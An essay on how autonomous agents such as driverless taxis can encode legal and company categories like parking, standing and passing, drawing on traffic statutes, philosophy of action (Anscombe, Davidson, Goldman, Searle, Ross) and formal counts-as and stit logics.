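# Encoding legal and social context in the action types of autonomous agents, with the self-driving car as the case

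## Movements, actions and the rules that classify them

An autonomous agent is a machine that chooses its own movements in pursuit of a goal. A driverless taxi is an autonomous agent, even while it is stopped at a kerb with its hazard lights on. Physically, its speed is zero, its wheels are a certain distance from the kerb and its lights are blinking. Traffic rules seldom refer only to physical facts like these. They forbid parking, require drivers to yield and restrict overtaking, so someone has to decide which of these words describes what the taxi is doing. The answer can differ between traffic law, the company that runs the taxi and the people walking past it. A programmer who wants the taxi to obey a rule about parking must first decide whose definition of parking to use.

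### One halt, several names

The Texas Transportation Code's *Miscellaneous Terms* (1995) defines standing, parking and stopping separately. To *stand* a vehicle is to halt it "other than temporarily while receiving or discharging passengers". To *park* is to stand it, except temporarily while loading or unloading passengers or merchandise. The meaning of *stop* depends on the kind of rule it appears in. It means to cease moving completely when the law requires a stop, but when the law prohibits one, it includes even a momentary halt, unless other traffic, a police officer, or a sign or signal makes the halt necessary.

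An occupant who merely sits in the car changes nothing, since the definitions of standing and parking cover occupied and empty vehicles alike. A passenger who is getting in or out changes a good deal. The consequences appear in a separate chapter, the Texas Transportation Code's *Operation and Movement of Vehicles* (1995), which bars standing and parking within 15 feet of a fire hydrant, except momentarily to pick up or discharge a passenger. Where a sign prohibits only parking, temporary loading of goods is lawful too. Suppose the taxi's position never changes:

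| What is going on at the kerb | Category in Texas | Ten feet from a hydrant | Under a no-parking sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rider is climbing in | Neither standing nor parking | Lawful if momentary | Lawful |
| A florist is loading a delivery, with no rider | Standing | Unlawful | Lawful |
| The taxi is empty and idle | Standing and parking | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A police officer has signalled the taxi to halt | Exempt from the prohibitions | Lawful | Lawful |

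A stop is harder to classify when the taxi is waiting for a rider who has ordered it but not yet reached it. According to Google's help pages for customers of Waymo, the robotaxi company, the car waits up to five minutes, though it may have to move sooner on a busy road. The Texas wording leaves it unclear whether the taxi is "receiving" a passenger during those minutes. The New York Vehicle and Traffic Law's *Basic rules* use much the same scheme but excuse a halt only "while actually engaged in" taking on or letting off passengers. A taxi with nobody at its door seems not to meet that condition.

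The definitions also have to be read together with the exemptions. Under the literal definition, a car waiting at a red light is standing, and Texas bars standing within 30 feet of a traffic signal on the approach to it. The other chapter exempts anyone who is obeying a traffic-control device. Software that contained the definition and the prohibition but not the exemption would treat every wait at the front of a queue as an offence.

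These definitions don't refer to hazard lights, but onlookers do interpret the lights. One person ABC15 interviewed about Waymo's cars named them among the small signs that a car has got into a "weird situation".

The operator has its own names for the halt, which do not match the legal ones. The first, a *pick-up*, lasts from the taxi's arrival to its departure. It therefore includes both the minutes of waiting and the seconds in which the rider gets in, which may fall into different legal categories.

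The taxi may instead be waiting for *remote assistance*, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not drive the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer specific requests from the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving. The ADS can use or reject the advice. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator on behalf of the truck developer Aurora that when no answer comes, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

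The third name is the *minimal risk condition*, roughly the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. A letter to the same senator from Zoox, another robotaxi developer, gives an automated pullover as an example. The Texas Transportation Code also defines the term, in the same chapter that prohibits stopping in places such as intersections, crosswalks and railway tracks. The exemptions from that prohibition do not mention minimal risk conditions by name. A taxi that shuts itself down on a crosswalk could therefore be in a minimal risk condition under one section and, unless a general exemption applies, in breach of another.

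Specialists disagree about what counts as a minimal risk condition. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars had put on their hazard lights and stopped abruptly at dark traffic lights. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a pause in an active lane that no human driver would make should not count. He bases this on the automation levels defined by the engineering body SAE International. At level 4 the system must handle its own failures, while at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. Smith would call a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it awaits advice. If it just sits in the lane, level 3 is arguably the better label, so how one halt is classified could change the level assigned to the whole vehicle.

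The same gap appeared in the drafting of the first global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UNECE's *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of its annexes. SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), an April comment on the draft, noted that the text did not require a report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. The concept describes a car's state and barely covers where the car has stopped, which is the main subject of the Texas list of forbidden places.

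### Movements, particular actions and action types

People use "action" for several different things in everyday talk. A *movement* is what the car physically does, meaning its speed, position and steering over time, described without reference to any rule. A *primitive action* is one of the smallest units the car can execute directly, such as a braking command. A *particular action* is a single occurrence at a specific time, such as a taxi stopping outside a pharmacy at 8:04 on a Tuesday. An *action type* is a category, such as parking, that covers many such occurrences.

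Movements and action types do not correspond one to one. Two taxis can brake along identical curves to identical positions, yet one is parking while the other is letting a passenger out. A driver can also park in different ways, by reversing between two cars, by driving forward into an angled bay, or without moving. Once the passenger has shut the door and walked off, the temporary exception for drop-offs ends, and a car that stays put is now standing and parking.

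A *setting* is a body of rules and practice that determines which action type a movement falls under. Traffic law, the company's rules and social custom on the road are each a setting. Each contains two kinds of rules, which *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) distinguishes in its survey of the rules that designers give to software agents. A *regulative rule* requires, forbids or permits an action type. A *constitutive rule* defines what belongs to the type, in the form "X counts as Y in context C", which comes from the philosopher John Searle's theory of institutional facts.

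Texas traffic law has both constitutive and regulative rules about passing. Under the constitutive rule, going past a vehicle that is moving in the same direction and returning to the original lane counts as passing, and so does attempting to. The regulative rule requires a passing driver to keep to the left of the other vehicle at a safe distance. Because attempts count, a car that pulls out, fails to get by and drops back has still passed under the statute, and the duty to pass at a safe distance applied to it throughout. Software that registered a pass only once the car was in front would apply that duty too late.

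A *brute fact*, such as the car reaching 50 miles an hour in the left lane, holds whatever the rules are. The car was also passing in the legal sense, which is an *institutional fact* because it holds only if a constitutive rule makes it so. Constitutive rules affect conduct indirectly, by determining which regulative rules apply. Mellema and colleagues give the example of an electric bike, which counts as a bike under Dutch traffic law. They add that such definitions can change with time and context, and that a law might still require a helmet on an electric bike but not on an ordinary one.

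Their account also includes rules that are physically impossible to break. If parents may not park in front of a school, the school can put a barrier around the spot. The equivalent in software is a hard constraint, a region that the planned path may never enter. But a barrier also keeps out parents who only want to let a child out of the car. It enforces a rule about one action type, parking, by preventing a whole range of movements, including some that the rule doesn't forbid.

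### Where a category can enter the driving software

A common ADS design runs in stages. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of labelled objects and their positions. Prediction estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a manoeuvre and computes a path, which is a series of positions with a time for each, and a controller converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle then repeats with new data.

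Every stage before the last can use categories. Perception has to identify school buses, which in Texas include a "multifunction school activity bus", so the correct label depends on statute as well as appearance. Prediction has to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in a queue, because the car should go around the first but wait behind the second. Planning uses a menu of manoeuvres, which is a list of action types chosen by whoever wrote it. The check on the finished path may need legal categories again, for instance to rule out a path that ends beside a hydrant unless a passenger is about to board.

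A request for remote assistance can also be a request for a classification. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, which amounts to a constitutive rule. The company said in a statement quoted by Smith that a car may still request a "confirmation check" before it proceeds.

Joseph Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, places the two vocabularies at different levels of the agent. The car controls only its speed and steering, while its goals include manoeuvres such as overtaking, merging and parking. He classes completing a parking manoeuvre as a "transient" goal, which the agent can drop once it is reached, unlike goals such as avoiding collisions, which it must maintain throughout. This usage is natural for an engineer but nearly the reverse of the legal one. Parking in the engineer's sense ends when the car comes to rest in its space, which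 is when parking begins under Texas law, because the law treats parking as a way of standing. A program that deletes the goal "park" at standstill therefore stops keeping track of parking just as the car starts to be parked in the legal sense.

Some developers train a single network to go from sensor data to a path, without separate stages. Sifakis reports growing interest in moving from these end-to-end designs, which the industry adopted early, towards modular ones. An end-to-end network need not contain a menu of manoeuvres. Its designers can still bring in legal categories, but only through the driving examples they select for training or through a separate check on the network's output.

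### Manufacturer's rules

The company's setting consists of *manufacturer's rules*, which are the priorities, limits and procedures that the developer builds into the car or imposes on its operation. Examples are the five-minute wait at a pick-up and Aurora's policy for unanswered requests. Some of these rules are code, and others are orders to the fleet. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo directed its cars to "pull over and park appropriately", as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Parking "appropriately" here means obeying the law, stopping where the company can collect the car and, presumably, not inconveniencing other people on the street.

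A manufacturer's rules can also create categories that traffic law lacks. May Mobility's letter to the senator describes remote staff who can suggest or approve driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Whether a manoeuvre is pre-approved is an institutional fact inside one company. This is separate from whether the manoeuvre is lawful, since a company may withhold advance approval from many manoeuvres that any licensed driver is allowed to make.

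In *How should autonomous vehicles drive?*, Bin-Nun, Derler and colleagues (2022) argue that driving decisions fall to developers because two roles have merged. Vehicle regulations used to apply to the manufacturer, who was responsible for brakes and airbags, while the rules of the road applied to the driver, who decided when to brake. The developer of a driverless car builds the system that makes those decisions. A human taxi driver beside a hydrant can see the passenger hurrying across the road and judge that waiting another twenty seconds will do no harm. The developer has to decide in advance whether the car may wait, for every hydrant in the city, and express that decision in a form a computer can execute.

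Traffic rules give limited help because they rely heavily on a driver's judgment. Industry guidance cited by Bin-Nun and colleagues calls for a "lawful driving plan", with exceptions where necessary to prevent collisions. The developer must then make the first decision about what counts as "necessary".

### The choice of vocabulary

In what terms, then, should a designer write the list of actions open to the agent?

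Physical terms are useful because the car can measure what they describe. Some regulation already uses them. Bin-Nun and colleagues describe international rules for partly automated cars that fix following distances, the clearance for a lane change and the maximum sideways acceleration during lane keeping. But a list that mentions only the car's own motion cannot distinguish a pick-up from parking. Adding physical signs such as open doors, approaching people and elapsed time would probably solve this for many purposes. Designers would still have to tune these signs to each legal definition, so they would still be using the legal category to judge whether the signs were right.

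If its action types were defined in legal terms, the agent could apply a prohibition directly, but there are many laws. In the United States the rules of the road vary by state, county and municipality, and some of them assume that the driver has a human body. Bin-Nun and colleagues mention a Singapore standard that exempts driverless cars from the duty to check the rear-view mirror before changing lanes. Traffic law also does not make some distinctions that the operator needs, such as the one between waiting for a customer and waiting for advice.

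A designer could instead keep several vocabularies and give each movement a label from every setting. The taxi would then be at rest 30 centimetres from the kerb, parked under Texas law, and in the fourth minute of a pick-up. This loses nothing, but the designer must also write the constitutive rules that connect each vocabulary to the car's movements, and decide what the taxi should do when the company's label permits it to stay but the legal label requires it to go.

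## Philosophical arguments on how one movement can be several actions

Giving one movement a label from each setting does not settle how many actions the car has performed. Philosophers have argued about the human version of this problem since the 1950s. In one of their stock examples, a driver signals a turn by extending an arm from the window, and they disagree about whether the arm movement and the signal are one action or two. Melden used a similar case to point out that whoever signals also does something that fits another description, such as raising an arm.

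### One action or several

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that one movement is a single action that can be described in several ways. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagined a man at a pump that supplies a house with poisoned water. He moves his arm up and down, works the pump, fills the cistern and poisons the people who live there, and she took these to be four descriptions of the same action. Davidson's example, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), is someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. In both examples, the later descriptions include more of the action's effects without adding further actions.

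Descriptions still matter on this view, because an event is an action only if it is intentional under at least one of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who bumps into someone behind them. The bump is an action if the person was jumping clear of a car, since it was also an intentional jump, but not if a dizzy spell caused it. Whether a driverless car intends anything is a separate dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker kind of action, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt found in animals. A spider crossing a table controls its own legs and moves them towards a destination. A car that steers itself to an address does something similar, so the question of how many actions it performs still applies.

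Alvin Goldman counted acts differently in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He held that an agent performs a separate act for every act type that a movement falls under, so the driver's arm extension and signal are separate acts. He then had to explain how the two are related. The lecture notes *Act individuation and basic acts* point out that the relation can't be causation, since flipping a switch doesn't cause the act of turning on the light.

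Goldman's answer was a relation he called level-generation, through which basic actions, which for people are bodily movements, generate further acts. Sometimes the circumstances are enough to generate the further act, as when a driver gets ahead of a car doing 45 miles an hour by driving next to it at 50. *Conventional generation* also requires a rule. In *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, the philosopher Frank Hindriks quotes Goldman's rule that extending an arm out of the window while driving counts as signalling for a turn. A passenger who puts an arm out to cool off makes the same movement without signalling.

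Level-generation runs in one direction, since a driver signals by extending an arm but doesn't extend an arm by signalling. It is also transitive, so if braking generates stopping at a line, and stopping there generates obeying a sign, then braking generates obeying the sign. It doesn't connect an act to its parts. Slowing down on the approach is part of turning right but doesn't generate the turn. A program therefore needs separate links for "part of" and "counts as", or it will record a right turn every time the car slows for one.

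The best-known argument for Goldman's way of counting relies on Leibniz's law, the principle that whatever is true of a thing under one name is true of it under any other. A driver's arm movement may be quick while the signal it gives is late. If the movement and the signal are the same event, that event is both quick and late, which sounds odd. Defenders of Davidson's view can reply that "late" here means "late for a signal", much as a slow racing car is still fast for a car. Claims about causes are harder to explain away. Pressing the pedal caused the car to stop, but it sounds wrong to add that stopping the car caused the car to stop. Anyone who thinks there was only one action has to accept the second claim as true and call it uninformative.

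### One record or three

Suppose a driverless car crosses a solid centre line to get round a cyclist. For about a second, its wheels are over the line, it is passing the cyclist as the traffic code defines passing, and it is outside the behaviour its company has approved in advance. A designer who follows Davidson would store one event with three labels, while one who follows Goldman would store three linked acts and give each its own duty, which would be to keep off the line, to leave the cyclist enough room, and to notify the company, respectively.

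The single event can also carry all these duties, provided that they are attached to its labels. One field marked "permitted" is not enough, because the company may permit something that the law does not. Keeping three separate records makes that mistake less likely but can lead to double counting. If the planner subtracts points for discomfort from every act, it penalizes one jerk of the steering three times and will start to avoid movements merely because they have many names. Under either scheme, physical effects such as discomfort should be counted once per movement, with duties attached to the labels.

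A programmer can also convert between the two schemes, either by giving the three acts a shared event number to recover the single event or by splitting the event by label to recover the three acts. If the conversion loses nothing, the choice of scheme doesn't change where the car drives, but it does affect how easy the software is to get right and where an investigator has to look in the log.

### Searle's formula on the road

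Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in C", fits the signal, with extending an arm as X, signalling as Y, and driving on a public road as C. On Searle's reading, which is close to Anscombe's, the Y term refers to the same thing as the X term but under an institutional description, as Tieffenbach explains. Hindriks instead follows Goldman in counting X and Y as distinct, and compares their relation to that between a piece of marble and the statue it constitutes.

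Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* uses the term *status function* for a function that an object can perform only because people collectively accept that the object has it. A solid painted line keeps cars out of the opposite lane only because drivers accept what it stands for, whereas a concrete barrier does so by its mass. A camera can detect the paint, but somebody has to supply the rule that makes it a boundary.

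Some offences can be identified almost entirely from physical facts. A speedometer reading and a posted number are enough to establish that a car is doing 70 in a 65 zone. The speed limit is a regulative rule in Searle's sense, since it governs conduct, such as driving at 70, that could exist without it. Failing to give way, by contrast, is possible only where a rule assigns priority. A car that rolls through a junction at a steady 20 miles an hour has not failed to give way if the road is empty. If another car is approaching from the side, one of the two may have failed to give way, but which one depends on the signs, the markings and the priority rule for that junction.

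The contrast between the two kinds of rule is less sharp than it looks, because a driver can be "doing 70" without any rule but can be "speeding" only if a rule sets a limit. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that both kinds of rule regulate conduct and allow it to be described in ways that presuppose the rule. Hindriks reports similar objections from Geoffrey Warnock and David-Hillel Ruben. Warnock thought it more or less accidental whether a language has a special word for keeping or breaking a given rule. Ruben held that an action involves a rule only under some of its descriptions.

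An engineer could also describe failing to give way in physical terms, such as entering the junction within a certain number of seconds of a car coming from the right where there is no sign of a certain shape. The full description would be long, and only someone who already knew the rule would group exactly those movements together. So the two offences differ mainly in how much of the traffic rules has to be built into a detector.

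A car doing 70 miles an hour where the limit is 65 is speeding under the statute, but it can also be driving normally by local custom. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) describes American highways with that limit where many cars travel at between 65 and 75. It sketches an explanation in which the police ignore small excesses, fine some drivers near 75 and fine everyone above it, until drivers treat 75 as the real limit.

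Software can get the two kinds of rule wrong in different ways. In a passage that Hindriks quotes, Searle remarked that it's hard to see how anyone could violate the rule for what constitutes checkmate. Similarly, a car can't violate the definition of parking, but its software can misapply it. That bug may then lead the car to break a rule about where to park.

The formula is hard to apply where nothing physical can serve as X. Searle had treated the blip on a bank computer's disk as the thing that counts as money, but in a published exchange the philosopher Barry Smith objected that the blip merely represents the money. Similarly, in traffic, a suspended licence or a fleet's permit to operate without drivers changes what a car may lawfully do, but a camera cannot detect either one on the road. The car has to get this information from a database.

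### Ross and the count of rules

If descriptions in terms of rules can be paraphrased away, the institutional words that connect facts to legal consequences may be unnecessary. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued this in his essay *Tu-tu*, first published in 1951, using an invented island tribe. In the tribe, anyone who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes *tû-tû*, and anyone who is *tû-tû* must undergo purification. Ross held that the word stands for nothing, and that legal words such as "ownership" work the same way.

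In *On tû-tû*, Brożek reconstructs Ross's reasoning. If "tû-tû" means having committed one of the offences, then "whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû" adds no information. If it means being due for purification, then "whoever is tû-tû must undergo purification" adds none. And if the word has a different meaning in each statement, it doesn't follow from them that the person who ate the food needs purifying.

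Ross still thought such words useful, because they save rules. Take "parked" in an imaginary town, where a car counts as parked in any of five sets of facts:

- its driver has walked away
- its driver is sitting inside with the engine off
- it is charging at a post
- it is still in a loading bay after the loading has ended
- a tow truck has left it at the roadside

Four consequences follow in each case. The owner owes a fee, wardens may inspect the car, it must be gone before street cleaning, and it must show a light after dark. Without the word "parked", the town would need a separate rule linking each of the five sets of facts to each consequence, or 5 × 4 = 20 rules. The word reduces the total to 5 + 4 = 9, with five rules for when a car counts as parked and four for the consequences.

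Lindahl and Odelstad (2006), in *Intermediate Concepts in Normative Systems*, give the general form. With *p* sets of facts and *n* consequences, the term reduces *p* × *n* rules to *p* + *n*. They credit the idea equally to Anders Wedberg, who published it in Sweden in the same year as Ross. The term doesn't always save anything, however:

| Sets of facts | Consequences | Direct rules | Rules with the term |
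|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

The term shortens the list only when (*p* − 1)(*n* − 1) is greater than 1. Ross's tribe, with three offences and one consequence, would have had fewer rules without it. The saving also depends on every set of facts having every consequence. If the town exempts charging cars from the fee, the direct list falls to 19 rules, while the list that uses the term rises to 10, counting the exception. With enough exceptions, the town would do better to add a second term, as Texas does by separating standing from parking.

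Ross's arithmetic is sounder than his claim that "tû-tû" is meaningless. Brożek shows that the same reasoning would make almost any word meaningless. If mangoes are food, and people must share food, then "food" comes between a fact and a consequence just as "tû-tû" does, yet Ross thought "food" referred to something real. Lindahl and Odelstad draw the better conclusion that such a term may have no *independent* meaning. Its meaning consists of the rules for when it applies and what follows when it does. A programmer can accept this without any metaphysics, since a variable called "parked" has an effect only through the code that sets it and the code that reads it.

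### Reducing constitutive rules to regulative ones

Hindriks and Guala make a more ambitious claim, that a constitutive rule is a regulative rule with a new word inserted in the middle. Their main example is farmland, but its payoffs also fit two cars meeting at a junction. If both enter, each scores 0. If one enters and the other waits, the one that enters scores 2 and the other scores 1. If both wait, each scores 1. The drivers need a signal for who should go, such as a traffic light or their order of arrival. If they go by order of arrival, and each is first half the time, they average 1.5 each. If each driver instead tosses a coin to decide whether to enter, they average 1.

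The solution consists of two strategies, one for each driver: go if you arrived first, and wait if you didn't. Hindriks and Guala condense such a pair into one regulative rule. At the junction, the rule would be that whoever arrives first has the right to go first. They then split the rule in two by adding a term, here "priority". A *base rule* gives priority to whoever arrives first, and a *status rule* gives whoever has priority the right to go first. Combining the two rules and removing "priority" restores the original rule, and the drivers behave the same under either version.

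The definition of "priority" introduces no hidden assumptions, because it passes two tests from the logician Nuel Belnap. A rigorous definition must allow us to eliminate the new term, and it must not let us derive anything in the old vocabulary that we couldn't derive before.

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, attacked an earlier step. The rule that supposedly summarises the two strategies includes a right, but the strategies themselves are orders, and he asked how the right "got in there". Landowners may use their land but are not ordered to. Similarly, a driver with priority at the junction may wave the other car through, and does nothing wrong by waiting. A planner with the instruction "go if you arrived first" would have to treat that courtesy as an error.

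Searle is right about that step, but his objection doesn't show that the rules need the word "priority". Once the language of the rules includes rights, a designer can write that the first car to arrive has the right to go first, without using the word. Hindriks argued in his earlier paper that people can have institutions without special names for them if they have the ideas of rights, powers, obligations and ordinary actions. So a designer could do without the names, but would still need a rule language that can express "may" as well as "must" and "must not".

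Searle also objects that a constitutive rule creates a new level of fact, which rules about existing behaviour can't do. He adds that nobody acquires land merely by getting there first, and suggests that a first-come rule better suits seats on a bus. Priority at a four-way stop is much more like a bus seat than like land, because it goes to whoever arrives first. Reducing constitutive rules to rules about existing behaviour may therefore work better for traffic than for property.

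Searle also disagrees with Hindriks and Guala about driving on the right. He says that, legal enforcement aside, he does so only because everyone else does, whereas his duty to keep a promise doesn't depend on whether other people keep theirs. He concludes that driving on the right isn't an institution in the sense that property is. Hindriks and Guala say the relevant difference is that English has no special term for the status involved. Searle's point about duty matters where practice departs from law. If a driver's obligations came only from what other drivers do, the limit on the American highway would be 75. Hindriks and Guala don't claim that obligations come only from practice, and they say any adequate theory has to retain the fact that the codified limit is 65.

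### What is lost without the term

Even if a designer can delete "parked" without changing the car's behavior, doing so has a first disadvantage, which is that the rules become harder to revise. If the imaginary town starts to treat a broken-down car as parked, the designer adds one rule to the short list or four to the long one, and omitting one of the four would produce a car that pays the fee but doesn't set its lights correctly. The difference is larger when the car moves to another town. Hindriks observes that the conditions for having a status usually vary much more from place to place than what the status involves. Where that holds for parking, the designer can replace the five rules that lead into "parked" and keep the four that lead out of it, whereas all 20 rules on the long list need rewriting.

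Brożek adds that a middle term ties a body of rules together. Splitting the direct list in half would lose no inferences, since none of its rules works with any other. He thinks connected rules are easier for people to understand, learn and apply. The terms also depend on one another, so removing one may not be enough. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Hindriks quotes, noted that writing baseball's rules without terms such as "score" would pack the whole rulebook into every instruction.

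New cases are also harder to decide without a concept like tû-tû. Brożek imagines a member of the tribe who kills an animal that is not a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. Elders who have the concept can see that the case resembles two they already know, and would probably order purification, whereas elders without it would have to devise a new rule. A town council facing its first driverless taxi, empty and waiting for advice from remote staff, could likewise ask whether the taxi is parked and settle all four consequences at once. This is convenient, but the result is only as good as the resemblance between the waiting taxi and a parked car. The council might sensibly want to require lights after dark but charge no fee.

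A middle term can also do harm. Lindahl and Odelstad discuss an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, an old ethnic slur for Germans. The condition for applying the word is German nationality, and the consequence is that the person is supposedly cruel. Adding the word to a language lets its speakers infer cruelty from nationality, which they couldn't do before, so it fails the second of Belnap's tests. Software can acquire a bad inference in the same way. Suppose one team sets "parked" to true whenever the car has come to rest at its destination, and another team, working from the statute, forbids parked cars beside hydrants. The program will then forbid a momentary stop there to let a passenger out. It combines the engineers' conditions for "parked" with the statute's consequences, which produces a prohibition that neither contains. Separate names, such as "parked in Texas law" and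 "parked for the controller", would prevent this.

### When the facts are uncertain

The philosophers' arguments show which designs are possible. A car can keep one record or several, and its rules can include or omit institutional terms. But the proof that 9 rules can replace 20 assumes that the facts are known, and a car often has to work with probabilities.

Suppose the software estimates a 40 per cent chance that a van ahead is parked. To go round the van, the car might need to be 90 per cent sure, in case the van is only queueing. To leave room for an opening door, 20 per cent might be enough. If the program first turns the estimate into a yes or no at 50 per cent, both rules use the answer "not parked". The car rightly stays behind the van, but it also leaves no room for a door to open. Direct rules with their own thresholds would get both decisions right, as would a program that kept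 the term "parked" but passed on the 40 per cent estimate instead of a yes or no.

Philosophical argument can't settle which arrangement works best in a car, because that depends on facts such as how often the car's perception is wrong, how much computing time the rules take and how often legislators change them. Engineers have to build and test the alternatives. It is at least feasible to turn constitutive rules into something a computer can run. King (2016) did this for laws and contracts in *Governing Governance*, using Searle's formula.

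## Formal models that put context into the definition of an action

Before a program can use Searle's formula, someone has to decide what the program may infer from it. If an empty, idle taxi counts as parked in Texas, may the program conclude that the taxi simply is parked? Does a rule about halting also cover a halt with a passenger at the door? Logicians have answered such questions in several ways since the 1990s, and their answers affect how much software has to change when the rules change.

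### Logics of "counts as"

In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced a logical connective for "counts as", writing A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". They were studying *institutionalised power*, the ability to bring about an official result through an act that an institution recognises. For example, raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid only if the auction's rules make it one.

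In their logic, the conclusion stays inside the institution. A second operator, Dₛ, marks what holds according to s, and an axiom links the two: from A ⇒ₛ B, one may infer Dₛ(A → B). Let A be "the taxi is empty and idle at the kerb", B "the taxi is parked", and s the Texas traffic code. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. The code contains the rule A ⇒ₛ B.
2. By the axiom, it holds in the code that if A, then B.
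3. It also holds in the code that A, so it holds in the code that B.

The program never derives the plain statement "the taxi is parked". It can therefore also store that, for the company, the taxi is not parked but in the middle of a pick-up. The plain statements "the taxi is parked" and "the taxi is not parked" would contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

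*The many faces of counts-as* (Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, 2008) treats counts-as statements as classifications and distinguishes three readings of them. The weakest, called contextual classification, requires only that every A is a B within the context. In this sense, an idle taxi counts as a stationary object in Texas, though it would anywhere else too. A stricter reading excludes such trivial cases by requiring that the classification fail somewhere outside the context. The strictest also requires the statement to be one of the rules that define the context, which makes it a constitutive rule.

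The distinction helps a programmer decide what to store. Texas needs no special rule saying that a driverless car left charging at the roadside overnight is parked, because this follows from the definition of parking and the fact that nobody is boarding or loading anything. If the program stores only the definition and derives such classifications from it, updating the definition after an amendment corrects them all. Classifications stored as separate rules may still reflect the old law.

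*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) uses input/output logic, in which a norm pairs conditions with a conclusion and is neither true nor false. The program stores obligations, permissions and constitutive norms in three separate lists. For example, a constitutive norm makes someone who signs a contract an employee, and a permission then allows employees to enter the office.

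One axiom of this logic, *strengthening the input*, is risky for traffic definitions because it extends any rule to more specific conditions. A program may infer from "a halt counts as standing" that "a halt to let a passenger out counts as standing", which is false under Texas law. The programmer has to write the exception into the conditions from the start, so that a halt counts as standing only if nobody is getting in or out.

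Even correct rules can fail to specify how the agent should move. Wiles's test case is an imaginary robot guard dog whose contract obliges it to "stop" anyone who comes within 100 metres of the house at night. The rules gave the right output in all five test scenarios, but Wiles points out that they don't specify whether stopping a person means warning, blocking or tackling them.

### Connecting an institution to a robot

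*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) describes the institution and the robot's surroundings separately and then pairs them. An institution consists of artifacts, roles, actions and norms. In football, these include a ball and two goals, the role of goalkeeper, the action of defending, and the norm that a goalkeeper must defend the team's own goal. The surroundings are described by a *domain*, which lists the actual agents and objects, the behaviours each agent can execute, and variables such as position that change over time.

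A *grounding* pairs agents with roles, behaviours with actions and objects with artifacts. For example, children playing football in a meadow can use two trees as goalposts, and a robot without legs can push the ball instead of kicking it, while the institution of football stays the same. Tomic and colleagues equate this pairing with Searle's "counts as".

Each norm stands for a set of *trajectories*, which record the value of every variable at every moment. For example, the norm that a buyer must pay stands for all trajectories in which the buyer executes a paying behaviour at least once. A trajectory adheres to the institution if it belongs to every norm's set. Tomic and colleagues formulate this check as a constraint satisfaction problem and demonstrate the framework on real robots.

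A taxi company could describe pick-ups this way, with a norm that they take place in a loading zone. But the grounding pairs a behaviour with an action regardless of circumstances. If the designer pairs "halt" with "pick up", the norm applies to every halt, so a taxi that stops at a red light outside a loading zone violates it. The designer can split the behaviour into "halt for a rider" and "halt for traffic", but must then classify the halts by hand before applying the framework. The framework is better suited to handling several settings at once, because a designer can ground the traffic code and the company's rules separately in the same car.

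### Action types and what an agent knows

Stit logic, named after "seeing to it that", describes actions by their results. It represents time as a tree branching towards the future, where each complete path is a *history*. At any moment, the agent's options divide the histories still possible into groups, for instance one for braking and one for driving on. The agent sees to it that the taxi stops if the taxi stops in every history of the chosen group. Basic stit logic has no names for the actions themselves.

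Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, added action types to stit ("seeing to it that") logic. According to *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018), Horty and Pacuit argued that a logic of action, knowledge and obligation needs action types. For example, when one of several face-down cards is the queen of diamonds, picking it is one of the player's options, but the player doesn't know which card it is.

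*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) formalizes the solution with two functions. A label function gives the type of action an agent performs in a situation, such as picking the leftmost card. An execution function gives the particular action that this type amounts to at a given moment. An agent *knowingly* sees to it that φ if the same type would guarantee φ at every moment the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Even if the leftmost card is the queen, a player who picks it doesn't knowingly pick the queen, because the leftmost card is different in other deals that look the same to the player.

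Suppose a branch hides the place where a no-stopping sign might be. The taxi pulls over, and there is no sign. It has stopped lawfully without knowing that the stop was lawful, because its cameras could not distinguish this kerb from one where stopping is prohibited. A log that recorded only the legal result would not distinguish this stop from a knowingly lawful one.

Horty and Pacuit's logic also requires that the same action types be available at moments the agent can't tell apart. "Pull over" meets this condition, but "stop lawfully" doesn't, because it is available only where there is no sign. So the agent must be able to select types in this logic from what it perceives, and the law has to be represented in the result φ. Parking in the legal sense qualifies as a type only if the car can detect everything the legal definition depends on.

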